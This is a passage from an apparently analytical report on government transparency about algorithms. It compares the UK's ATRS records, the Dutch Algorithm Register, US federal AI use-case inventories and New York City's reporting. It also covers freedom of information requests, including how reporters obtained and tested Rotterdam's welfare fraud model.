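In *Government Departments*, a written answer to Parliament, the minister Murray (2026) called the ATRS "a policy mandate rather than a legislative requirement". He said the government enforces it through spending controls, which require a team to commit to publishing a record before it gets money for a tool the ATRS covers.

The guidance for officials is less strict. The UK government's *Publish a record of algorithmic tools using the ATRS* (2025) lets a team meet the commitment by showing how it plans to publish. During the spending process, only teams whose requests have certain ratings, such as high risk and importance, must explain how they are meeting it. A team that answers "no" must give its reasons but is not automatically rejected. This guidance came out a year before the minister's answer, so the controls may have become stricter since.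 Even so, they apply when a team asks for money, so they give officials little leverage over a tool that a department has already paid for.

### From six records to more than 120

Few public bodies published anything while the ATRS was voluntary. By February 2023 they had explained only six tools in current use, according to the Public Law Project's *The Tracking Automated Government register* (2023). Computer Weekly reports that the total was seven in March 2024, a month after the government announced the mandate.

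That same month, public bodies responding to a survey for the National Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence in government* (2024) reported 74 deployed uses of AI. Dividing the seven published records by 74 would not give a compliance rate, because some of those uses were probably internal and needed no record. In the same survey, eight of 32 organisations said they always or usually complied with the ATRS. Only seven records existed, so at least one of the eight had probably published nothing, perhaps because it believed that none of its tools qualified.

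The mandate had little visible effect for most of a year. GDS began with 16 ministerial departments and the tax authority, leaving other departments and the arm's-length bodies for a second phase. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, told the Guardian that the public sector "hasn't taken seriously enough the need to be transparent" about algorithms, according to *How is AI being used in UK government* by the law firm Burges Salmon. The government published a new batch of records the following month.

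The British register had 33 records by January 2025, according to the Public Accounts Committee's *Use of AI in Government* (2025). The committee, a group of MPs that examines public spending, said slow progress on transparency was putting public trust at risk. It asked DSIT for an update within six months on how well departments were complying.

The total reached 59 records in May 2025 and 125 by April 2026. The second figure comes from *Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on the OECD's AI policy website. *The closest thing to a public register of government AI*, an undated page by the private research group Tesseract, gives a probably later count of 136 records from 73 public bodies, none of which had published more than six.

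Public bodies published seven records in more than two years under a voluntary standard, and about 118 in the two years after the mandate. This is good evidence that the mandate, together with criticism of departments that ignored it, increased publication. But some of the new records came from bodies with no duty to publish. Of the 36 records that GDS described as recent in May 2025, ten came from local government and the devolved administrations.

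### What it took to meet the 2025 target

The Government Digital Service set itself the target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record for every in-scope tool that government departments had identified as of March 2025. *Designing transparency for government AI* reports that the service met this target.

This target was much narrower than the mandate. It left out arm's-length bodies, although many of them have the same duty to publish as departments. It also left out tools that departments adopted or noticed after March 2025, and it relied on departments to identify their own tools. If a department had ten tools that needed a record but had identified only six by the deadline, it could meet the target by publishing six records, although the mandate required ten. Identifying all ten would have given it more work to do to meet the target.

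GDS says that meeting the target gave it "a full picture" of how central government services use data and algorithms. Two months after the deadline, Murray told Parliament that no single reporting system counted every AI tool in use across government. Both statements could be true, since many AI tools do not need a record. But outsiders have no independent count to check GDS's claim against, and neither the target nor the announcement that GDS had met it included the number of tools departments had identified.

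### A register compiled by outsiders

The Public Law Project, a British legal charity, launched its own register in February 2023. It listed 41 tools at launch and 55 by October, all used by public bodies to make or inform decisions about matters such as policing, benefits and immigration. Each entry describes what the charity knows about how the tool works, which factors it relies on and whether it might affect some groups more than others. The register also flags tools for which nobody has assessed the effects on equality or data protection.

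The Public Law Project, a charity, designed the register for lawyers, researchers, journalists and people affected by the decisions. The charity's legal director contrasted the register's 41 tools with the six that the government had explained. The comparison shows that outsiders could find many tools that the government had not described. It does not show how many bodies broke a rule, because publishing an official record was voluntary at the time, and the register also includes tools used by police forces and local councils, to which the mandate still does not apply.

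The official register has since grown to 125 records, more than the charity's register had in 2023, but it could still leave out most of the charity's 55 tools. Only a tool-by-tool comparison would show how many of the 55 now have an official record. In *Most Australian government agencies aren't transparent about how they use AI*, researchers at ADM+S, an Australian centre that studies automated decisions, judged that the British situation had "slightly improved" since the press criticism of late 2024.

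### Who reads the British records

The government had reason to expect few ordinary readers. Before writing the standard, it commissioned the research firm BritainThinks to ask members of the public what they wanted to know about its algorithms. Participants in the resulting study, *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, wanted all the information to be available, preferably in one place online, but expected journalists and researchers to examine it for them. BritainThinks called algorithmic transparency a "very low engagement topic" and thought that publishing the information might slightly increase understanding and trust.

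Public trust has nonetheless remained one of the government's main arguments for the ATRS. GDS lists a March 2026 evaluation of how well the records increase public understanding of the government's algorithmic tools and trust in its use of them. GDS does not seem to have published the method or results, and its short description says only that it "analysed published records". Such an analysis could show whether the records are complete and clearly written, but GDS would need evidence from people who had read them to learn whether the records affect trust.

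The UK government's search page, *Algorithmic transparency records*, lets visitors filter the records by organisation, region and stage of development, among other things. Visitors can also sign up for email alerts and send feedback, but the page does not show how many people use it.

Each record has its own web page, which makes it hard to see patterns across the register. Tesseract therefore wrote software to collect all the records into a single dataset, with the publishing body, tool, description and date of each. This took far less searching than Gerchick and colleagues needed to build their dataset of New York's bias audits. The Public Accounts Committee simply cited the small number of records as evidence that the policy was progressing too slowly. Like the researchers in New York, it was judging the disclosure mandate itself.

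### The Dutch count of unregistered systems

The Dutch Algorithm Register covers national and local government. A member of parliament described it as a response to the childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud, in a question published by the lower house (Tweede Kamer). Under a 2023 national policy, public bodies were to register all AI systems with a significant impact by the end of 2025. Government departments promised to register at least their high-risk systems, as defined by the EU's AI Act, by the same date.

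For *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (2024), the Dutch Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) asked 70 national bodies to list the AI systems they were using and any they had experimented with in the previous five years, then looked for those systems in the register. All 70 replied. They listed 433 systems, of which 22 (5%) were in the register. The same check would help in Britain too.

The 5% is the share of all 433 systems that were registered, but only 120 of those systems were in use. Another 167 were current experiments, 141 had ended and the status of five was unknown. At most 22 of the 120 systems in use, or 18%, were registered. Neither percentage is a compliance rate, because the deadline was more than a year away and, as the responsible minister pointed out, some systems did not need an entry, such as experiments that had not affected citizens or businesses. Some senators later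 wrongly described the 5% as the share of high-risk systems in the register.

The Algemene Rekenkamer relied on the bodies' own answers without checking whether they were correct or complete, and it excluded military and national security systems. Its count of 433 is therefore an imperfect denominator, but it still gives a much better idea of what the register was missing than the register alone could.

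The bodies classed 30 of their systems as high-risk. The auditors warned that the bodies have an incentive to classify systems as less risky, because high-risk systems must meet stricter rules under the AI Act. A lower classification can also exempt a system from the departments' promise to register. The bodies could not show a risk assessment for 54% of their systems, so many classifications may have been little more than guesses.

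### What officials say about filling in the register

Entries are slow to appear because registration takes time and expertise, according to a 2025 ministerial letter reproduced on berthub.eu. Many public bodies are short of IT staff, whom they also need to modernise old systems. The letter's figure for algorithms still to be registered is only a first estimate. The justice and migration ministries set up a project team in 2023 to help their organisations publish entries, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer.

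In the Eerste Kamer's *Verslag van een schriftelijk overleg* (2025), a written exchange with the Dutch senate, the junior minister for digitalisation said his ministry checks each entry before publication, provides templates from suppliers and has a team to help with registration. Senators noted that some parts of an entry are optional and asked who makes sure bodies fill in the relevant ones. In reply, the minister mentioned the ministry's checks and its talks with local authorities about improving quality.

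Some entries may be missing because officials do not realise that a tool selects people by risk. In 2025 two research firms, Pro Facto and Hooghiemstra en Partners, questioned public service providers about software that selects applications or files for closer inspection. They noted that the providers may not recognise all of their risk-selection tools as such. The Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties' *Beleidsreactie onderzoek geautomatiseerde risicoselectie* (2026) reports that the ministers responsible reached the same view from their own conversations. They add that risk selection, which involves profiling people, can be hard to distinguish from ordinary selection. The study was small and was not about the register, and the ministers caution against generalising from it.

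### Who consults the Dutch register

The same exchange with the Eerste Kamer contains little evidence of public use, and the minister gave no visitor figures. Senators asked how citizens would find the register and whether the government planned a publicity campaign. The minister said he was discussing the best approach with local authorities, and suggested that letters about individual decisions might one day refer people to the register.

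Parliament has made some use of the register for oversight. The lower house asked the government to map its risk-selection tools by publishing them there, and ministers have since reported on progress. The Court of Audit has also used the register, though mainly to find out what was missing from it.

People whose cases a tool has selected have little reason to look in a register. The service providers in the 2025 study said their decisions do not mention whether risk selection played a part, although some were working on this. The Dutch data protection authority had advised that people should be able to find out about the selection when a decision follows.

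The senators pointed to France as an alternative. As they describe French law, an authority that bases a decision on an algorithm must tell the person concerned and explain in plain language how the algorithm contributed. Without that notice, the decision is invalid. Such a rule would put the information in a letter people already have reason to read, which fits Fung and colleagues' view that disclosure works best as part of an existing routine. It would also give public bodies a stronger reason to comply than either register does. The Dutch government agreed to consider responses to the French approach in its review of administrative law, and promised parliament an update on the review in October 2026.

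## Lists of AI systems kept by US federal and city agencies

US federal agencies must publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. President Trump introduced the requirement in an executive order in December 2020, and Congress later wrote it into statute in the Advancing American AI Act. The requirement therefore has a firmer legal basis than the British and Dutch registers, which rest on government policy. It has also stayed in force through two changes of president, though each new administration has altered what agencies must report.

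### What an entry must contain

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House, tells federal agencies what to report. Under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), each entry describes one "use case", a specific purpose for which an agency uses AI. The form has 23 general fields, though not every use needs all of them. They include the problem the AI is meant to solve, what it produces, who supplied it, what data went into it and whether it uses people's personal information. The agency must also state whether the use is in development, on trial, deployed or retired. If the agency classes a deployed use as "high-impact", it must fill in nine more fields about risks, including testing, monitoring and how people can appeal.

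The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies do not have to publish inventories. Other agencies leave out national security systems and most basic or applied research, but they must include research that aims to build a tool for the agency or that already influences decisions about individuals. For 20 common uses, such as drafting documents, writing code or sorting email, an agency only has to confirm on a shared list that it uses AI that way, unless the use is high-impact.

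Each agency posts its list on its own website as a machine-readable file, and OMB later combines the lists. Agencies can withhold all or part of an entry on grounds such as the exemptions in the Freedom of Information Act. OMB forbids them from withholding information to avoid embarrassment or hide a violation of the law, but it does not require them to publish how many entries they have withheld.

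### The Stanford search for inventories

The first inventories were due by March 2022. That autumn, Lawrence, Cui and Ho checked which agencies had published one (*The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, 2023). The executive order did not list the agencies it covered, so they had to make their own list. They started with a federal sourcebook of 278 agencies and removed the military, intelligence and independent regulatory agencies that the order exempted, which left 220. They looked for each agency's inventory at the web address agencies were supposed to use, through searches of the web and the agency's own site, and in the government's AI.gov library.

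Many of the 220 were parts of larger departments, as the Federal Aviation Administration is part of the Department of Transportation. The researchers therefore counted agencies in several ways:

| Agencies counted | Number | Without an inventory | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, counted separately | 220 | 168 | 76% |
| All, grouped by parent department | 78 | 61 | 78% |
| More than 400 employees, counted separately | 125 | 78 | 62% |
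| More than 400 employees, grouped by parent | 37 | 21 | 57% |
| Already known to have tried AI, counted separately | 49 | 23 | 47% |

Most of these figures are hard to interpret because the order did not make clear whether an agency with no AI had to publish a statement saying so. A missing inventory could therefore mean that the agency had nothing to report. The last row largely avoids this problem because an earlier study for the government had found AI at all 49 agencies. It is the best evidence that agencies were ignoring the order, although some of the 23 without inventories may have stopped using their AI tools after the study or used AI only for exempt research. OMB has since required agencies that use no AI to post a notice saying so.

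Published inventories also had obvious omissions. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and had built a public website about it, but its parent department left the system out of its inventory. The Department of Energy listed 45 uses, none of them from its fossil energy office, which had earlier advertised more than 60 AI projects. After the researchers released their findings in December 2022, at least eight agencies published an inventory or an explanation, which the study may have prompted some of them to do.

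### The Government Accountability Office's review

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the quality of the early inventories. Its report *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covers 23 large civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported a total of 1,241 uses of AI to OMB for the 2022 fiscal year and marked 888 as suitable for release. GAO compared the entries with the official instructions, ran electronic tests for obvious errors and questioned officials.

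GAO found that only five of the 20 agencies gave complete information about every use. Thirteen left out required details, such as the office responsible or the stage of development. Nine gave stages of development that were not among the permitted answers. The Department of Veterans Affairs, for example, entered "FDA approved". Nine agencies included a total of 277 research projects that the rules excluded, and the State Department listed 15 uses that it later decided were not AI.

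These results look better than Stanford's partly because GAO examined what large agencies had sent to OMB, while the Stanford team looked for anything the public could see. GAO's method can detect blank fields and duplicates but is poorly suited to finding systems that an agency never listed. GAO told 15 agencies to correct their inventories. The Department of Homeland Security submitted its 2023 inventory as proof that it had done so, but GAO still found gaps.

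### The 2024 and 2025 inventories

Both reviews cover the first years of the requirement, and agencies now publish far more. The counts below come from *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), in which the think tank Brookings studied three years of inventories.

| Inventory | Agencies | Entries | Entries flagged as higher-risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 21 | 710 | n/a |
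| 2024 | 41 | 2,133 | 351 (16%) |
| 2025 | 41 | 3,611 | 445 (12%) |

The number of AI uses listed by federal agencies grew by 69% between 2024 and 2025. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) gives an increase of 105% because it compares the full 2025 list with OMB's first combined list for 2024, which left out agencies that reported late. That first list had 1,757 entries and, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024* (2024), none from the Departments of Transportation and Education. The 2024 total had reached 2,133 by 23 January 2025, according to OMB's *2024 Federal Agency AI Use Case Inventory* (2025).

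Even 69% overstates the growth in AI use. Without NASA, which went from 18 entries to 425, the growth from 2024 to 2025 would be about 51%. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*) that the agency's actual use had not changed much. NASA had started to include research and development projects in its inventory. It had also reported 390 uses for the 2022 fiscal year, and GAO's 2023 review criticised it for including research among them. Its inventory therefore shrank and grew again mainly because it changed what it counted.

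Agencies also differ in what they include. Some list statistical programming languages such as R as a use of AI, occasionally more than once, while others leave them out. Brookings adds that the inventories omit AI deployed through the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting body that Trump set up in 2025.

The 2025 inventories came out late. OMB had asked agencies to publish them by 2 December 2025, but moved the deadline to 28 January 2026 after a 43-day government shutdown. The Small Business Administration posted its first inventory in March. The combined list followed on 14 April, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). As of early December 2026, there was no sign of the 2026 inventories or of instructions for them.

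More than 85% of the entries for deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventory lacked some of the required information about managing risks or listed a safeguard as still in progress. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on AI policy in the Biden White House, told FedScoop that Veterans Affairs had described its safeguards in more detail the year before.

### How the definition of high-risk AI changed

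In 2024, agencies had to flag any use affecting people's rights or safety in which AI controlled or "significantly influence[d]" the outcome. The Trump administration replaced this requirement with the high-impact category, which covers only uses where AI is the "principal basis" for a decision or action. As with New York City's hiring law, an organisation can argue that the final decision rests mainly on human judgement, and outsiders can rarely check whether that is true.

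Brookings compared the AI uses it could match across the two years. Of those labeled higher-risk in 2024, 175 kept the label and 32 lost it. The 32 include nine law enforcement uses at the Department of Justice. One of the 32 helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency explained that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision. Eight other uses gained the label.

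Offices within a single department can also apply the test differently. Immigration and Customs Enforcement decided that a use was not high-impact if its output was not the principal basis for a decision. Customs and Border Protection labelled such uses high-impact, even while noting that officials did not rely on the output alone.

Agencies have a reason to avoid labelling a use high-impact, and Dutch auditors warned of the same incentive in their own government. US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to make high-impact uses meet minimum safety practices or end them. FedScoop reports that several agencies edited their inventories around that time, some to add detail and some to remove the high-impact label. The inventories do not contain enough information to tell whether these edits reflect a more careful assessment or a wish to avoid the rules.

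### Following a system from one year to the next

OMB requires agencies to give each use of AI an ID that they must not reuse, and to list a system they stop using as retired in the next inventory. But it lets them delete the ID column from the version they publish, which makes it harder for the public to follow a system over time. In 2025 several agencies published lists without IDs, including the Department of Health and Human Services, which reported more uses than any other agency. OMB's combined lists for 2023 and 2024 omitted the IDs for every agency.

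Suppose an agency lists a "Claims Sorter" in 2024 and renames it "Benefits Assistant" in 2025. Readers with the IDs could see that both names refer to one system, but to other readers it would look as if the agency had dropped one system and added another. An entry could also disappear because the agency withheld it, decided that it no longer met the criteria, or retired the system without reporting it. Even a correctly reported retirement can disappear from the list after a year, because agencies need to list a retired use only once.

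Brookings used agency and name to match more than 1,000 of the 2024 entries, roughly half, to entries from 2025. Some of the others reappeared under new names.

Tool names can be misleading even within a single year's lists. In 2025, two Department of Justice offices listed what appears to be the same tool, PATTERN, which predicts whether prisoners will reoffend and has been linked to decisions about early release. One office called it high-impact and the other did not, and neither described any safeguards. If only one entry appears next year, a reader who goes by the name will not know whether an office has stopped using PATTERN or the department has removed a duplicate.

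Old copies of these lists would help, and some agencies keep them online even though OMB does not tell them to. The Federal Reserve's *AI Use Case Inventory* (2026), for example, offers its 2024 and 2025 lists on the same page.

### Who uses the federal inventories

Journalists have regularly used the inventories. FedScoop, a news site about government technology, analyses them each year and asks agencies to explain odd results, which led NASA to explain its sudden increase. Officials use them too. Eric Ueland, a deputy director of OMB, has cited the growth in reported uses when praising the government's adoption of AI.

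Congress uses the inventories mainly through its auditors. *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025), a GAO report requested by members of Congress, used 11 agencies' entries to show that their reported uses of generative AI rose from 32 to 282 in a year, though part of the rise may reflect better reporting. GAO's analysis goes beyond checking compliance with disclosure rules, which is all that most readers of New York's bias audits have managed.

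There is less evidence that civil liberties groups have worked with individual entries. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) publicised GAO's criticisms in its *GAO Report* (2023), and the American Civil Liberties Union's Massachusetts branch has a copy of OMB's page for the 2024 list on its data site. When the copy was made in January 2025, 59 people had bookmarked OMB's page on GitHub, the code-sharing site that hosts it, and 12 had signed up for updates. These numbers are a poor measure of readership because anyone can download the list without an account. There seems to be no evidence that people affected by the systems have read the entries.

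Some of the most useful checks on agencies' AI inventories have come from inspectors with access to agency staff. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) found a pilot programme for detecting fraud in pandemic loans that was missing from the agency's inventory. The inspector general believed the programme was high-impact. SBA managers disagreed, even though its model could flag loans as fraudulent, but the agency accepted all six recommendations, including one to set up a process for collecting information on every use of AI. Outsiders can sometimes find clues to a missing entry too. Federal contracting records mentioned a $300,000 contract that the SBA signed in January with the software company Palantir for a fraud prevention pilot.

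### New York City's own algorithms

New York City also requires its own agencies to report the algorithmic tools they use, under Local Law 35, which is separate from its hiring law. The city publishes the results every year. Lawrence and colleagues write that an earlier task force on the city's automated decisions failed largely because its members could not agree on which systems to count.

A spokesman for the city's technology office told Route Fifty (*State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance*, 2026) that the March 2026 report documented a "record number" of tools, but did not give the number in his statement. Even an exact count would not show how many tools were missing from the report, since a record could mean that agencies had bought more software or had become better at reporting it.

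In 2023 the State Comptroller, whose office also reviewed enforcement of the hiring law, audited how the city governs its AI. The audit looked at a sample of agencies, including the police, the schools and the child welfare agency, and found "incomplete and ad hoc approaches". The Comptroller's follow-up found that by April 2026 the city had only partly carried out the audit's recommendations. The city had defined AI, issued preliminary guidance on generative AI and begun to assess the risks of some tools. But it still had no complete inventory and relied on agencies to report their own tools. Some risk assessments were voluntary, and the public had no formal way to raise concerns about a system.

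The city council has passed laws that could address some of these problems. They require the city to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which would analyse agencies' tools, assess their risks and handle complaints from the public. The office was due by June 2026. That summer, City Hall said it had budgeted for six positions, but Route Fifty found no further announcements about the office's work.

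## Freedom of information requests about algorithms

An outsider who suspects that an agency has left a system off its inventory can file a public records request for documents about the system under a freedom of information law. In much of the world, outsiders have few other options. According to the *Global Index on Responsible AI* (2026), only 18% of countries require their governments to disclose the AI systems they use, the lowest score of any indicator in the index.

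### From request to lawsuit

The US Freedom of Information Act applies to federal agencies, and each state has a similar law for its own agencies and local governments. Under the federal Act, anyone can ask for records without giving a reason, but the request has to describe the records well enough for staff to find them. The agency normally has 20 working days to say whether it will comply.

Staff then search their files. They do not have to write anything new or answer questions, so someone who asks how a program chooses which families to investigate may get nothing. Requests for the program's user manual, the contract and any study of its accuracy are more likely to succeed.

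Next, staff check the records against nine exemptions, which protect things like national security, personal privacy, internal deliberations and trade secrets. If only part of a document is exempt, they should black out that part and release the rest. A requester who thinks the agency searched badly or withheld too much can first appeal to a more senior official there, then sue. In court, the agency has to justify what it withheld.

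Few journalists go to court over their requests. The FOIA Project's *When FOIA Goes to Court* (2021) counted 697 federal lawsuits by news organisations and reporters between 2001 and 2020, or about 35 a year. Lawsuits are slow, but they can work. In June 2016, the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal institute, asked New York's police for documents about software that predicts crime. It sued under the state's freedom of information law that December and won a court order a year later.

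A freedom of information request comes from someone who intends to read the answer, whereas a document published under a disclosure mandate may never be opened. Requesters can also calculate a response rate, because they know how many requests they sent. An agency that is covered by the law and never replies has broken it, so its silence is easier to interpret than a missing bias audit in New York. A reply that no records exist is harder to interpret, because the agency may have searched badly.

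Requesters have to know or guess what to ask for, so even a thin entry in an official register can help by naming a system. Freedom of information laws leave out many organisations that use algorithms. A requester cannot use these laws to get a bias audit from a private employer, and the federal Act does not apply to Congress (Congressional Research Service, 2020) or to the federal courts.

Records normally go only to the person who asked, though federal agencies must post those that three or more people have requested. A single request can also lead to wider publication, as happened with the web logs of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC).

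### What researchers received

Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman, two American law professors, tested how much a determined requester could learn about the predictive software that state and local governments use. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), they filed 42 requests in 23 states about six widely used programs. Officials used these programs to help decide, for example, which defendants to release before trial, where to send police patrols and which reports of child abuse to investigate.

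Brauneis and Goodman were more interested in the policy choices behind each program than in its source code. For instance, a tool that flags families for investigation needs a threshold. Lowering it identifies more children in danger but also sends investigators to more families who have done nothing wrong. Brauneis and Goodman wanted to know who had made such choices, on what grounds, and whether anyone had checked the results.

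Only one of the 42 requests, or about 2%, got a full answer. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, supplied both its model, with the factors and their weights, and a substantial account of how its designers had developed it. A much larger share of agencies sent something, but not a full answer.

The 2% does not measure compliance, because an agency with no relevant documents can obey the law and still send none. The 42 requests were also not independent, since many of the agencies used the same programs and a single developer that insisted on secrecy could defeat several requests. Allegheny County had an unusual advantage because academics had built its tool and the county owned it.

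Katherine Fink, who studies the media at Pace University, also examined federal agencies. For *Opening the Government's Black Boxes* (2018), she reviewed the laws, official opinions and court rulings that bear on whether agencies must release algorithms, and analysed how agencies had responded to requests for them. Both the policies and the responses were inconsistent, so a refusal by one agency is a poor guide to what another will do.

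Some of this inconsistency comes from the agencies rather than the algorithms. Selin and Butcher (2024) sent the same request to 248 state agencies and found that the strictness of a state's law only partly explained what they released. An agency's function, policy mission and leadership also mattered. Differences between replies about two algorithms may therefore reflect the agencies more than the software.

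### Missing records, silence and cost

Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies often had little to release. Many had never written down what they wanted a program to achieve or how they would judge it, and some had bought software without making the developer explain how it worked. Trade secrets, which Brauneis and Goodman had expected to be the main obstacle, were a smaller problem, though agencies did make overly broad claims of secrecy.

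Winning an appeal does not help if the document was never written, since a judge can only order an agency to release documents that exist. The problem has to be fixed when the agency buys the software. In *Transparency's AI Problem*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the law professor Hannah Bloch-Wehba proposes that governments consider openness as well as price when they compare bids, and make data sharing a condition of the contract.

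Some agencies have begun to ask vendors for more information before buying AI. The GovAI Coalition, a group of American public agencies, wrote a factsheet with 23 open-ended questions for vendors to answer. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026) is the first empirical study of the completed forms. An obvious weakness, reflected in the title, is that the company answering the questions is also trying to make a sale. Still, an agency that keeps the completed form has at least one document to release.

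Other requests fail because the agency does not reply, or replies by asking the requester to do more. MuckRock (2026), a site that helps people file requests, reports that federal agencies are sending more letters asking whether requesters are "still interested", and that they often close the case days later if they get no answer. This may reduce an agency's reported backlog even though the requester has received no documents.

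Fees stop some people before they get any records. Federal agencies can charge commercial requesters for searching, reviewing and copying, but journalists and academics pay only for copying. State and local rules vary. If a city charged $30 an hour and needed 40 hours to search its emails for mentions of a program, the requester would owe $1,200 before knowing whether the emails were worth reading. Nobody seems to have counted how many requests about algorithms people have dropped because of fees.

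Documents that do arrive may be wrong. When journalists at The Lens asked New Orleans about its surveillance equipment, the city answered some of their requests with incomplete and inaccurate records, according to a review of state records laws and "smart city" technology by NFOIC (2022), a coalition of American open-government groups.

### The trade secret exemption

The federal Act's fourth exemption covers trade secrets and confidential commercial or financial information that an agency obtained from outside government, so it matters most when an agency has bought its software. An agency normally cannot use this exemption to withhold a model it wrote itself, though other exemptions may apply.

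For 45 years, most federal courts usually let an agency withhold a company's information as "confidential" only if publishing it was likely to cause the company substantial competitive harm. The US Supreme Court rejected this test in 2019, in a case about supermarkets.

The Argus Leader, a South Dakota newspaper, asked the Department of Agriculture how much each shop received in food stamps, the federal benefit that helps poor people buy groceries. The department refused. After a trial, a district court decided that publishing the figures was unlikely to do the shops substantial competitive harm and ordered the department to release them. The Food Marketing Institute, a grocers' trade association, took over the appeal when the department gave up.

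The Supreme Court ruled for the grocers. According to the Department of Justice's summary, *Food Mktg. Inst. v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), information is confidential at least where it is "customarily and actually treated as private by its owner" and the owner gave it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The court did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary.

Suppose a company sells an agency a program that scores benefit claims, and the agency holds a list of the 40 factors the program uses. If competitors already use much the same factors, publishing the list would do the company little harm, so under the old test the agency would probably have had to release it. Under the new test, the agency can argue that the list is confidential because the company has never shown it to outsiders and the agency promised not to either. A company can therefore largely meet the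 new test by routinely keeping such information private.

The Congressional Research Service's *When Does the Government Have to Disclose Private Business Information* (2019) suggests that the ruling may make some companies more willing to give the government information, because they have less reason to fear publication. This could matter for algorithms, since Brauneis and Goodman found that agencies often failed to get enough information from developers. But the public benefits only indirectly if agencies have to keep that information confidential.

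Some of the old test may also survive. In 2016 Congress amended the Act so that an agency can withhold exempt information only if it reasonably foresees harm from releasing it. The amendment did not apply to the Argus Leader's request, which was filed in 2011. In Seife v. FDA, a 2022 case about drug trial records, a federal appeals court held that the agency must foresee harm to the supplier's commercial or financial interests. If the information is found to be confidential, a requester can therefore still argue that releasing it would not cause that harm.

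None of this directly binds states, which have their own trade secret laws. The ruling came after Brauneis and Goodman's requests, so it cannot explain their results. In *Access to Algorithms*, Bloch-Wehba writes that people who ask how an automated system reached a decision about them are often told, at every level of government, that the information is proprietary.

### How reporters obtained Rotterdam's welfare fraud model

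From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used machine learning to help decide which welfare recipients to investigate for fraud. The consulting firm Accenture built the first version, and the city took over its development in 2018. The model gave a risk score to each of about 30,000 recipients.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, had been asking public bodies across Europe about software of this kind. Many refused to release technical details, often because they thought fraudsters would learn how to avoid detection. But Rotterdam handed over its source code, the list of variables, evaluations of the model's performance and the handbook its data scientists used, according to *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023), which Lighthouse produced with the magazine WIRED.

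The reporters still could not calculate anyone's score, because the source code for a machine learning system sets out how to train and run a model, but the trained model is stored separately. Rotterdam's model was a set of 500 decision trees, each of which sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions and adds a little to the final score. The city released the trained model only when it faced possible court action. The reporters also obtained the training data, which described 12,707 people the city had previously investigated.

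They could now test the model, so they ran it on imaginary recipients, changing one characteristic at a time to see how the score changed. If an imaginary man scores lower than an otherwise identical woman, the model itself is using sex as grounds for suspicion. Being female, being young, having children and speaking poor Dutch all tended to raise a person's score. Language ability is closely related to ethnic background, so the model could disadvantage migrants without using ethnicity as a variable.

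The 315 variables included the length of a person's last relationship and whether they played sport. Others were based on caseworkers' impressions. The model could not process caseworkers' written comments, so the city had reduced some of them to whether a comment existed, which meant a compliment and a complaint could have the same effect on the score. A register entry would probably have described these variables as "information from case files", and readers could not have discovered the problem from that description.

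The test changed one characteristic at a time, so it could miss the effect of several together, and real men and women differ in more than one variable. It also scored imaginary people, so it cannot show whether the city wrongly investigated a real person.

Rotterdam had already stopped using the model in 2021, after a critical external review, so the 2023 publication cannot have caused it to stop. The case is much better evidence that outsiders can use records than that their work changes what an agency does. Amsterdam later let Lighthouse and its partners examine a model the city had tried to make fair. The city had dropped that model after a pilot in which it still produced biased results.

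Few requesters could repeat the Rotterdam work. It took persistence, a credible threat to sue and people who could rebuild a machine learning system. It also depended on the city having kept the model, the code and the evaluations. Many of the American agencies in Brauneis and Goodman's study could not have supplied these even if they had wanted to.

### Who files requests and how long they wait

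Journalists and researchers file only a small share of federal requests. Margaret Kwoka, a law professor, examined the request logs of several agencies for *FOIA, Inc.* (2016) and found that businesses were the main requesters at many of them. Commercial requesters accounted for more than two-thirds of requests at both the SEC and the Food and Drug Administration. Some acted as intermediaries by reselling the records to other companies, a role that legislators probably did not have in mind.

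At other agencies, requesters mostly want their own files. In *First-Person FOIA* (2018), Kwoka describes people who have no better way to get them, such as immigrants who need their files to fight deportation. Kwoka argues that agencies should create simpler processes for these people, which would also free staff for requests about what the government is doing.

Law Street Media's *FOIAengine*, an article based on a commercial database of request logs, counted well over 100 federal requests about AI during part of 2025. The news media filed 36 and non-profit organisations 25, compared with six from executives and five from lawyers. More than 25 requesters did not name an organisation, so companies may have filed more than these figures suggest.

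Requests about algorithms join the same queues as other requests. Federal agencies received about 1.5 million requests in the 2024 financial year, and their backlog of overdue requests grew by a third, to about 267,000. The Columbia Journalism Review reported in February 2026 that the number of staff handling requests had stayed flat. Even requests that agencies class as simple take up to 44 days on average. Requests about algorithms are rarely simple, because staff may have to consult a vendor and someone who understands the software.

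Requesters' use of AI may be making the queues longer. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces Britain's freedom of information law, says in *Freedom of Information (FOI) and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that it may explain why many public authorities received more requests in 2025. Officials told the regulator that AI-written requests can be long, repetitive and hard to understand, and that some cite legal rulings that do not exist. Authorities must still answer them if they meet the ordinary legal requirements.

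### Requests for officials' chatbot conversations

Since 2025, journalists have also requested records of what officials type into language models. In March 2025, New Scientist obtained some of the ChatGPT conversations of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary. He had asked, among other things, why small businesses were slow to adopt AI and which podcasts he should appear on. In the United States, The New York Times requested federal officials' chatbot transcripts, according to Law Street Media.

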